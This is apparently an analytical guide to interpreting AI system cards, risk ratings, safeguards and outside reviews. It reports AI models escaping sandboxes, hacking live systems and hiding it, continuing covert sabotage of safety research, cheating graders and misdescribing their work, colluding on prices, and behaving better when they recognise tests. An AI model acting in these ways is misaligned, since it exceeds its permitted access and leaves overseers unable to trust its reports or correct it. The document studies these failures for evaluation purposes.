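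Taken to an extreme, this reasoning would make every result count against a model, whether it passed or failed. To avoid that, a reader needs evidence that would look different under the two explanations. A test unlike anything in training can provide it. Peralice found that Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the tasks in a set designed to tempt it, but did cheat on a task with exploitable flaws from an ordinary programming benchmark. It also sometimes misdescribed its own solutions, so that a cheating run looked honest at first. Peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, but has become much better at avoiding recognisable traps. If that is right, the fall from 39% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test may also be partly due to the model's ability to recognise a trap.

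Developers know about this problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview has a section on "contamination or 'Goodharting'". The second term comes from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it directly. Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors, for fear that they would learn to hide their reasoning. In its revision of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI identified which alignment tests it had built after training. That information is worth looking for, because a model can't have been trained on a test that didn't exist yet, though it may have been trained on similar ones.

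### The incidents of July 2026

Real incidents provide a check that developers don't design. Between July 25 and 28, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorised action on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

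Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives Mythos 5's share as nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%. In the most serious case, the model tried to involve a stranger who maintained a piece of open-source software. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

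The June claim of a "low" level of misaligned behaviour would not have led a reader to expect this, partly because it summarised many kinds of behaviour. If difficult hacking tasks made up 1% of an assessment, a 21% failure rate on them would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. The claim could therefore be accurate as an average but a poor guide to behaviour in the situations where a failure would do the most damage.

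The incident is limited evidence in the other direction too. It involved one difficult exercise, and AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and used Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards in Anthropic's general releases. We can't estimate a failure rate for ordinary use from it. The sandbox results in the November card fit the incident, since Mythos 5 had the worst rate of the five models, but Anthropic published that comparison afterwards, so it doesn't count as a prediction.

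AISI couldn't establish how far Mythos 5 recognised that its targets were real. Anthropic had similar incidents in its own hacking tests, where it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model online. A model that believes it is in a test may take less care because it thinks nothing is at stake. Evaluation awareness may therefore have made behaviour worse in these cases, so a developer can't assume that tests always make a model look better behaved than it is. The belief that it is in a test is also only a partial excuse, because a model that suspects tests everywhere may one day mistake a real situation for a test.

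OpenAI had its own incident in July, when its agents escaped from a secure test, broke into Hugging Face's systems and tried to hide what they had done. In this case there had been a warning. On June 26, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) described the new safeguards as the company's "most robust yet", but METR's assessment from the same day reported a higher rate of attempts to deceive or get around restrictions. Much of that evidence came from monitoring OpenAI's internal use, which supports giving real transcripts more weight than staged tests.

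OpenAI then built a test modelled on the incident. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the permitted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards did so in 48% of runs. This shows that OpenAI responded to a known failure, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure, particularly if Astra's training included anything similar to the test.

### From "very low" to "low"

Until August 2026, Anthropic gave a mostly reassuring account of the risk that a misaligned model would contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". In its February 2026 report, Anthropic again rated the risk very low, arguing in part that its alignment assessment had found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. In April, it said Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model but probably also its riskiest, because greater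 ability makes any failure more serious. According to Mowshowitz, the Opus 5 card reported in July that alignment had improved again.

On August 14, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gave its reason as "increased uncertainty". The company had already released Mythos 5 by then, so the new rating reflected less trust in its earlier evidence about its models, rather than a sudden decline in Mythos 5's behaviour.

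The dates complicate this account. The August report covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and the AISI incident began ten days later. If that incident influenced the rating, Anthropic must have looked beyond its cut-off date. To learn what changed the rating, a reader can check which incidents the report discusses and how much weight it gives each one.

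A higher risk rating doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are riskier than those of a company that reports no change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought moderately better of the company because it had disclosed mistakes it could have kept quiet, assuming it hadn't left out the worst ones.

Neither "very low" nor "low" comes with a probability, so the size of the change is unclear. In November, Anthropic again rated the risk as low for Mythos 5.2, although the model recognised tests more often and was better at acting covertly. The model escaped sandboxes much less often, but this is reassuring only to the extent that it wasn't behaving well because of the test. Anthropic's outside evaluators and its monitoring of internal use provide better evidence for the rating. METR has also signed an agreement to investigate the incidents in Anthropic's own tests, with access to staff and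 to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred.

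## Is the tested system the one people use?

AISI ran Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the 21% failure rate describes a system that most customers can't use. Many numbers in system cards have a similar limitation. Developers test a model at several stages of training and in several set-ups, but they release only some of these versions and keep changing them afterwards.

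### Several systems under one name

A result may come from any of the following:

- An early snapshot, which the developer saved before it finished training the model. Outside testers often get one of these because they have to start before the release.
- A version without trained refusals, like the one SecureBio used for its DNA-screening task.
- The finished model on its own, with its refusals but without filters.
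- The finished model behind its filters.
- The product, which adds tools, standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt) and a setting for how long the model reasons.

Different versions of a system are worth testing for different purposes. A developer that wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen model should test it without refusals or filters, but it needs a separate test of the product to learn what an ordinary customer can get from it.

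A snapshot can be weaker or stronger than the final model. Anthropic suspected that the one in its biology exercises for Mythos 5.1 was weaker, while the early Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was stronger. A likely reason for the difference in Mythos 5.2, reported by Help Net Security, is that during training Anthropic limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models.

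Five questions usually identify the system behind a number:

1. Which version of the model did the developer test, and when?
2. Did that version have its trained refusals?
3. Which filters were on, and what happened when one of them triggered?
4. How long could the model reason, and what tools and instructions did it have?
5. Which products does the result cover, and what has the developer changed since?

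### One model, two sets of safeguards

Like their predecessors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters block a high-risk hacking task or a biology request, Anthropic sends the user an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for hacking or Opus 5 for biology. Someone who selects Fable 5.2 may therefore get answers from three models.

| Result | System behind it | What it tells a Fable 5.2 user |
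|---|---|---|
| Found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws | Mythos 5.2 | Fable may do worse, because Opus 4.8 answers if a filter triggers |
| Found 81.3% of the same flaws | Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled | Little, since this is another model in a set-up the public doesn't get |
| Went outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Mythos 5.2 | Fable probably behaves similarly on tasks its filters allow |
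| About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 with its filters, in three Anthropic products | The user should see fewer interruptions in those products |

Disabling the safeguards on Opus 5.5 makes sense for comparing how well two models find software flaws, because otherwise the score would also depend on how often the safeguards triggered. But the 81.3% score doesn't measure how much help a customer would get from Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz notes that its cybersecurity safeguards are similar to those on Fable 5.2, so the public version of either model might score lower.

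Anthropic also applies results from one version to the other. In June, it reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. This is reasonable for requests that no filter blocks. When a filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead, so a reader also needs the system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Both cards predate Fable 5.2, so they can't cover how the older models behave when they take over a conversation from it.

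Fallback models also complicate outside tests. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and that one run cost about $2,200 "including fallback costs". The fallback model, Opus 4.8, therefore probably gave some of the answers. The score is a fair measure of the product, but it may understate what the underlying model can do.

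The division between the two versions is also less strict than their names suggest. Organisations normally have to pass Anthropic's vetting to use Mythos 5.2, but Claude Enterprise customers can use it without vetting through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

### What does "55% fewer blocks" mean?

The 55% reduction comes from Anthropic's early testing across its Claude app, coding tool Claude Code and work tool Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, so a biologist can expect a smaller improvement than 55%. If these two categories made up nearly all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

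The figure is good evidence that Anthropic now wrongly blocks fewer people. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5, it expected the filters to trigger in less than 5% of sessions and conceded that they would catch some harmless prompts. Suppose one session in 1,000 is malicious. A filter that triggers in 5% of sessions then stops 50 out of 1,000, and at least 49 of those are harmless. When nearly all blocks are false alarms, a large fall in blocks must come mostly from fewer false alarms.

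For the same reason, readers can learn almost nothing from the figure about the harmful requests that get through. There are so few of these requests that even a large change in their number would hardly affect the total. In the invented example below, users make 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the new filter blocks 55% fewer requests than the old one.

| | Old filter | New filter, if it is just as strict on harm | New filter, if it is looser |
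|---|---|---|---|
| All blocks | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 910 | 360 | 410 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 10 | 60 |

Anthropic could truthfully announce 55% fewer blocks in either case, even though the looser filter lets through six times as many harmful requests as the old one. So the block rate can't confirm Anthropic's claim that the new safeguards are just as robust as the old ones.

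Press reports also describe the figure differently. Help Net Security writes of fewer "blocks", while Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* has fewer "unneeded" blocks and Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* has fewer "unnecessary" ones. Counting blocks can be automated, but counting unnecessary blocks requires someone to decide which requests were harmless. If Anthropic did that, its method and error rate would be worth knowing.

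This was the second large cut in about two months. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If both announcements counted biology blocks the same way, Fable 5.2 has about 9% as many as Fable 5 (0.15 × 0.60). That may be a great improvement, since Fable 5's filters were crude. In his review of that model, Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he understood why Anthropic preferred false alarms to misses. But after two such cuts, comparing the latest filters with the original ones would be more useful than comparing them only with the previous set.

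### Settings and updates

OpenAI's reports have a similar problem with reasoning settings. In the system card for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because those account for the vast majority of use, and capability tests at the maximum setting, to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but a reader can't conclude that the model is as safe as reported when a user selects the maximum setting to get the reported capabilities.

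The setting can also vary from one test to another. OpenAI ran its test of whether GPT-6 Sol and Luna deceive users about coding work at maximum effort, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). It also chose some of the tasks because they were likely to elicit dishonesty, so the results aren't failure rates for normal use. Readers also need to check whether a card reports separate results for OpenAI's Pro setting, which spends more computing time on each answer. If it doesn't, they have to assume that the ordinary results apply to Pro too. Free and paid users may also get different models or settings.

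A product may have safeguards that a test leaves out. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the previous ChatGPT model at refusing prohibited sexual content. OpenAI responded that it applies an extra system-level safeguard to prevent graphic material. The score is for the model without that safeguard, so it probably makes the product look worse than it is. A reader would need a second score, with the safeguard on, to know how much it helps.

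A model's name can stay the same while the system changes. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna for its Work and Codex products and for developers, but not yet for ordinary chat. It documented them in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card on September 22. On October 7, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update with its own tests of jailbreaks, mental health conversations, deception and the treatment of users under 18. A claim about how well "GPT-6 Sol" resists jailbreaks therefore needs a date and, ideally, the name of the product.

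OpenAI warned in August that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because it changes its policies, test questions and graders. Subtracting the September scores from the October ones therefore may not show whether the models improved. Developers can solve this by running the old model on the new test as well, as OpenAI (2026) did in September when it updated some of its alignment tests and added new results for GPT-6 Astra. It also corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which it had run with the wrong configuration. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The model was already on the market, but an agent that works continuously gives it more opportunities to act without supervision.

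Developers also change filters after release, so results for earlier filters may no longer apply. After someone reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained an improved filter to block it. In June, Anthropic also corrected the Fable 5 card's description of an initial version of the safeguards on AI development. If a developer fixes a fault only in an app's system prompt, businesses that connect to the model directly don't get the fix.

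### When safety depends on the safeguards

These differences became more important in 2025, when developers changed their main argument about biological weapons. Until then, they had mostly argued that their models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. In the middle of that year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged that their most powerful models might be. They now argued that their safeguards would stop people from misusing the models and that their security would stop criminals from stealing them.

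OpenAI made the same kind of argument for GPT-5.6 in 2026. It treated all three models in the family as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and claimed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the dangers. It adapted the safeguards to each model, so evidence that they work on the largest one, Sol, doesn't automatically apply to the smaller Terra and Luna.

The older argument needed evidence about the model alone. If a model can't help with a weapon, it doesn't matter whether a filter is on. The newer argument depends on the whole system, every day that it is in use. A rough formula shows what a reader needs to know. Let *c* be the share of use that the filters cover, *u* the share of the time that they are working, and *d* the share of harmful requests that they catch while they are working. Then

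share of harmful requests stopped = *c* × *u* × *d*

Suppose a developer reports that its filter catches 99% of harmful requests, but the filter covers only 95% of use. It then stops about 94% of harmful requests, so about 6% get through instead of 1%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that attackers don't look for the gaps in coverage.

A filter's coverage is as important as its quality. The Next Web has reported that Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off, so the filters' catch rate was irrelevant to those chats. Fable 5.2's safeguards also monitor for patterns of misuse across several requests. Anthropic is still testing a way to do this for businesses that don't let it store their conversations, and eligible customers can use the models before adopting this method. A reader should ask what monitoring covers them in the meantime, and should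 also check what covers the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal use.

Theft matters too, because a thief who copies a model can run it without the filters. In 2025, Anthropic claimed to be well protected against organised criminals, but its security standard did not cover insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process its models. OpenAI claimed to have reduced the risk enough but gave little detail.

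A filter's **uptime** is harder to judge from outside. A system card can describe the filter on the day of release, but a reader needs a record of later failures that shows how long each one lasted and whether the system blocked requests or let them through during that time.

**False alarms** should be reported next to the catch rate, because a filter that blocks everything catches every harmful request. They also give an AI developer a commercial reason to loosen its filters. Developers using Fable had complained about its interruptions, and the founder of one company told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. Each fall in false alarms should therefore come with a new test of what the filters miss.

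**Independent testing** has to include the filters too. Help Net Security reports that AISI, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Those tests are evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour. To check the claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the old ones, outsiders would need to attack the public version with its filters on, and do so again when Anthropic changes the filters.

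## How do wording and comparison shape what a report seems to say?

A developer can test the right system and report accurate results but still leave readers with the wrong impression. That impression depends heavily on which results the developer puts in the summary and which older model it uses for comparison. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, looked for such problems in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how Anthropic reported its results but didn't test the models.

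### The CAISS analysis

CAISS found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because those results depend on in-house testing software, private methods, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't select. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the full analysis, *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card: A Detailed Analysis*.

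According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators could test only Fable 5, and each had to decide whether to count answers from its fallback model, so their scores didn't all measure the same thing.

CAISS also objected that Anthropic disclosed declines in results quietly and under a reassuring headline. The researchers considered this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence shows. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and called the problem industry-wide.

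CAISS made two criticisms that applied only to Anthropic: it had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, and it had added a safeguard that lowered the model's performance without telling users. But CAISS also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about contamination and how its models compare with competitors'. These findings are consistent, because Anthropic could disclose less than it used to and still disclose more than its rivals. Simula's summary includes no reply from Anthropic.

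### "Seven times more likely"

Simula reports in its summary that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The figure comes from tests by AISI, whose results Anthropic published in the card. AISI had each model act as a research agent inside an AI company. Mythos 5 never compromised the research when it started a task normally.

The sevenfold increase comes from another test. AISI gave each model a record of work in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging the research, and checked whether it would continue the sabotage.

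| Model | Continued the sabotage | Mythos 5's rate compared with this model's | Reasoning didn't match output, among runs that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 14% | | 69% |
| Mythos Preview | 2% | 7 times as high | 68% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1% | 14 times as high | 15% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 14 times as high | 0% |

The figure of seven is therefore correct for one older model, Mythos Preview, in one unusual situation. It is also less exact than it looks. If AISI rounded to whole percentages, 14% could be anything from 13.5% to 14.5% and 2% anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, so the ratio could be as low as 5.4 or as high as 9.7, even before counting random error.

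A ratio also doesn't tell readers how common the behaviour is. In real use, a model has to begin sabotaging its work before it can continue, so

rate of continued sabotage = chance of beginning × chance of continuing

If both models began in one task out of 10,000, Mythos 5 would continue in 14 tasks per million and Mythos Preview in 2. If both began in one task out of ten, the figures would be 14,000 and 2,000 per million. The ratio is seven in both cases, but the second would be a disaster and the first might not be. AISI's normal tests suggest that Mythos 5 rarely begins, but AISI's statement in the card omits the number of runs, so readers can't use the rule of three to set an upper limit on how often it does.

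AISI still called the increase noteworthy because small missteps could escalate into larger ones, and because one misbehaving copy of a model might lead other copies to misbehave. It also warned that a model may never encounter such a situation in real use.

Nearly equal percentages can also mislead when they are shares of groups of different sizes. Among the runs where the models continued, Mythos 5 reasoned one way and acted another in 69%, and Mythos Preview in 68%, but Mythos 5 continued far more often. If those percentages hold for every run that continued, covert sabotage occurred in about 9.7% of all Mythos 5's runs and 1.4% of Mythos Preview's. The 0% for Opus 4.8 means little, because that model continued in only 1% of runs, which left AISI few cases to examine.

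### The headline and the details

In its launch post, Anthropic described Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In the card's executive summary, it added that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview, an older model. Someone who read only the post would have missed that comparison. AISI's 14% figure is on page 130 but not in the executive summary.

Other tests in the card also went against the headline. Mythos 5 took destructive actions in coding work more often than Opus 4.8, although such actions were rare and the test used situations chosen to provoke them. Andon Labs, which has models run a simulated vending-machine business, found that Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent the other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8. But its rate of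 collusion was still more than double that of Opus 4.8 after Andon Labs adjusted for the number of emails.

Anthropic based its headline on an average over about 2,900 automated investigations, and an average can hide declines on specific tests. CAISS is right that a reader wouldn't guess these declines from the headline.

Its other two examples are weaker. It criticised a decline in how the model handles conversations about self-harm, but Anthropic had admitted in the executive summary to "some regressions". Anthropic also claimed there that new instructions in its Claude app had largely solved the problem, though those instructions wouldn't help people who use the model through another company's product.

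CAISS also found Mythos 5 less effective against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. According to the executive summary, the model scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use, so its defences were weaker than one model's and stronger than the other's. It also achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from an outside company, Gray Swan.

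A reader can check a summary by looking up the numbers behind every "similar", "comparable" and "broadly". The scale of a chart is also worth checking. Anthropic warns that many of its charts stop short of the maximum score of 10, which makes small differences look bigger.

CAISS could make its criticism because Anthropic had published AISI's statement, including the unfavourable figures. A company that left such a statement out would appear to have fewer problems, so counting the declines in each company's card is a poor way to rank the companies.

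### The hidden safeguard

In the first version of the card, dated June 9, Anthropic described safeguards that would limit Fable 5's effectiveness at developing frontier language models, for example at designing the chips to train them. It wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". A user who had read the card could know that the safeguards existed but couldn't tell when they had made an answer worse.

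Two days later, Anthropic replaced it with a filter that passes such requests to an Opus model, and rewrote the card to match. Simula's summary refers to the US government order that shut both models down, which The Next Web dates to June 12. Simula therefore published its criticism after the replacement, but doesn't mention it.

The criticism of the original version is still fair. An outside evaluator who measured Fable 5's skill at AI development would have recorded a low score without knowing that a safeguard had caused it. Developers of rival models would not have known about the safeguard's effect either, and might have trusted poor advice because it seemed to be the best the model could produce.

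### Following one measure through several cards

A single card rarely shows whether things are getting better or worse, so it helps to compare one measure across several editions. Anthropic's rating of alignment risk, which rose from "very low" to "low" in August, is a good one to practise on.

| Edition, 2026 | Rating | Point to notice |
|---|---|---|
| April, Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | The risk rose and the label stayed the same |
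| June 9, Mythos 5 | "Low" in the summary, "very low" in the main text | Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25 |
| August, risk report | Low | The label changed |
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Low | Anthropic cited increased uncertainty |
| November, Mythos 5.2 | Low | The label stayed the same as other evidence changed |

The April wording, which comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, shows that a rating can hide a change. The version a reader uses also matters. Because of the June mistake, anyone who relied on the uncorrected summary would have dated the move to "low" two months too early. In June, Anthropic also considered new ways harm could arise, because Fable 5 was going to the general public. These included a model undermining decisions inside major governments. The same label therefore covered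 more dangers than before.

A conclusion can also stay the same while the company becomes less sure of it, and a table of verdicts would not show that change. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

The best source for comparing numerical scores is usually the newest card that includes the older models' results on the same test. AISI reran its tests on the older Claude models for the June card, so its four rates are more comparable than rates copied from four separate cards. Even then, an older model may have changed. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that its comparison scores come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ from those it published at launch.

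Readers should also check that a name still refers to the same test. A day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic renamed its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to distinguish it from the public leaderboard. Someone who had combined scores from the two into one series would have seen a trend that didn't exist.

Developers also replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI introduced Production Benchmarks because its older Standard tests had become less useful for measuring progress. The new tests are built to resemble difficult examples from real conversations. Because they are harder, a lower score on them doesn't mean that the model has become less safe.

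A simple spreadsheet is enough to track all this, with a row for each measure and a column for each card. Each cell should record the score, the test version, the settings and the model used for comparison. If a cell is empty, the developer may have dropped the test, and the reader can check whether it gave a reason, as Anthropic did for its DNA-screening test.

### The choice of comparison model

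According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 described the model as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 in all areas. For the risk thresholds that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed, Anthropic instead compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5 and judged the two about equally capable.

Both comparisons are reasonable. Customers want to know how much better Opus 5 is than Opus 4.8, the model they already have, while a threshold depends on whether it is more capable than Mythos 5, the company's most capable model. But the second comparison leaves out what changed for the public. Mowshowitz thinks that on the most dangerous tasks Opus 5 is much closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8. Few people could use Mythos 5, so the release of Opus 5 gave the public a large increase in those abilities, even if it didn't advance Anthropic's frontier.

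Mowshowitz makes a more serious accusation about Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. He claims Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always won. He thinks the clearest case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

His review confirms part of this. Google compared Argon with 3.1 Pro on forbidden content and with 3.8 Flash on resistance to prompt injection. This change doesn't show that Argon would have scored worse than the model left out of each comparison. It could be innocent, since 3.1 Pro dates from February and Google may not have run newer tests on it. To confirm the charge about sycophancy, a reader would need scores for both older models on the same test, with at least one of them scoring better than Argon.

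A developer that can choose which older model to compare a new one against can report more wins, even if the new model is no better. Suppose a new model and two older ones rank in random order on each measure. The new model beats any one older model half the time. If the developer can pick either older model for each measure, the new model fails to win only when it ranks last, so it appears to win two thirds of the time. With *k* older models to choose from, the share is *k*/(*k* + 1).

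Over ten independent measures, being free to choose which of two older models to compare against raises the expected number of wins from 5 to 6.7. The chance of winning all ten rises from about 0.1% to 1.7%, which is still small. So if Argon did win every comparison, some of the improvement is probably real, though Google could have shown this more convincingly by including both older models every time.

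### Comparing different developers

Comparisons are harder still when the models come from different companies. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to make them easier in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* by condensing model and system cards to the size of trading cards. They collected 22 of these documents, totaling about 476,000 words, for their newsletter Free Systems. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words.

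Few of the companies' test results can be compared directly. Some companies report dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful, and many tests are used by only one company. When two companies report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tasks, tools or amounts of reasoning. Several familiar benchmarks are also close to saturated.

Free Systems' *Model Cards* now covers 28 models from nine developers, and 16 of the cards are for OpenAI and Anthropic models. Putting the cards side by side helps readers see what a company hasn't reported. But a card has no room for the conditions behind each score. The GPT-6 Astra card shows 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out unfamiliar games. To compare that with another model's score, a reader would first have to find out which tools and settings were used for each.

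In June, The Next Web reported that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 by 80.3% to 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software problems, and treated the 22-point gap as a measure of how far ahead Fable 5 was. But according to Anthropic's card, its figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards. Fable 5 may well be better at programming, but readers can't know the size of its lead without checking that both models had the same tools, time and number of attempts.

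The best comparisons come from one group running the same test on every model. The Fable 5 card includes an example, which supports the credit CAISS gives Anthropic on this point. AISI and the non-profit Meridian Labs ran Petri, an automated behaviour test, on models from several developers, using the same 173 scenarios for each. Three models from different companies judged every transcript, so that no developer's model did all the grading. Mythos 5 roughly tied with other recent Claude models for the best results on nearly every measure.

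This is stronger evidence about how Mythos 5 compares with its rivals than scores taken from separate cards, but it has limits. Petri's users and tools are simulated. Anthropic also created the test before handing it over to Meridian, so the scenarios may suit Claude models better than others.

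## What do outside reviewers add?

A group that runs one test on many companies' models can show how the models compare, but not whether a developer's argument is sound or whether the company follows its own rules. Among other outside groups, testers examine the model, reviewers examine the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the developer's conclusion, and auditors examine how the company makes and carries out its safety decisions. A system card may call any of this work "external", but the access and conditions differ.

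| | Testing the model | Reviewing the argument | Auditing the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model, ideally also without refusals and filters | The full report, the evidence behind it, and staff who can answer questions | Internal records, unreleased systems, and staff in several departments |
| Who pays | Sometimes the developer | The developer, or a non-profit from its own funds | The developer, or a non-profit from its own funds |
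| Who may redact | The developer, if the contract covers confidential material | The developer, ideally with the reviewer's public opinion on each cut | The developer, within limits the two sides negotiate |
| Who decides on publication | Often the developer, which may only summarise the results in its card | The reviewer, unless the developer has a veto | Whoever the contract names |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the same access to a model as an ordinary customer, and that system cards sometimes left out the evaluators' names. Evaluators' contracts with developers are usually secret. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, one such contract can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

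Outside testing also tends to come late. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often see only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

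### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

Anthropic has had METR review two of its reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's reviews of Anthropic's section on AI research are separate.

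For that review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. In a publicly available checklist, METR also listed the assumptions its conclusions would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one, but the answers are not public.

Anthropic at first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. METR asked for details, which a reader of the public report could not have done. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

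METR had less success in checking whether Anthropic's answers were true. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted report and the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Both reviews rate each of Anthropic's main claims separately, so readers can count the verdicts.

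| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version that METR rated | After Anthropic's revisions | As METR first received it |
| Claims METR agreed or mostly agreed with | 16 of 16 | 14 of 15 |
| Claims with a significant problem in the reasoning | 3 of 16 | 8 of 15 |
| Problems severe enough to overturn the main conclusion | None | None |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Check for confidential material, no changes | Redaction and a general veto, one point reworded |

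METR rated the two reports at different stages, so the rise from 3 to 8 significant issues doesn't show that Anthropic's reasoning got worse. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant issues, and Anthropic's revisions helped bring the number down to 3. In 2026, METR published one review of the February 11 version and another of the revised March 3 version. The second review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommends reading the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

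In both years, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low. Its main reservation in 2025 was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims by something like instinct, without writing them down in its reasoning. Its two major objections in 2026 were that Anthropic relied on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model had recognised them as tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence to put an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also said it would have been less confident overall if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident.

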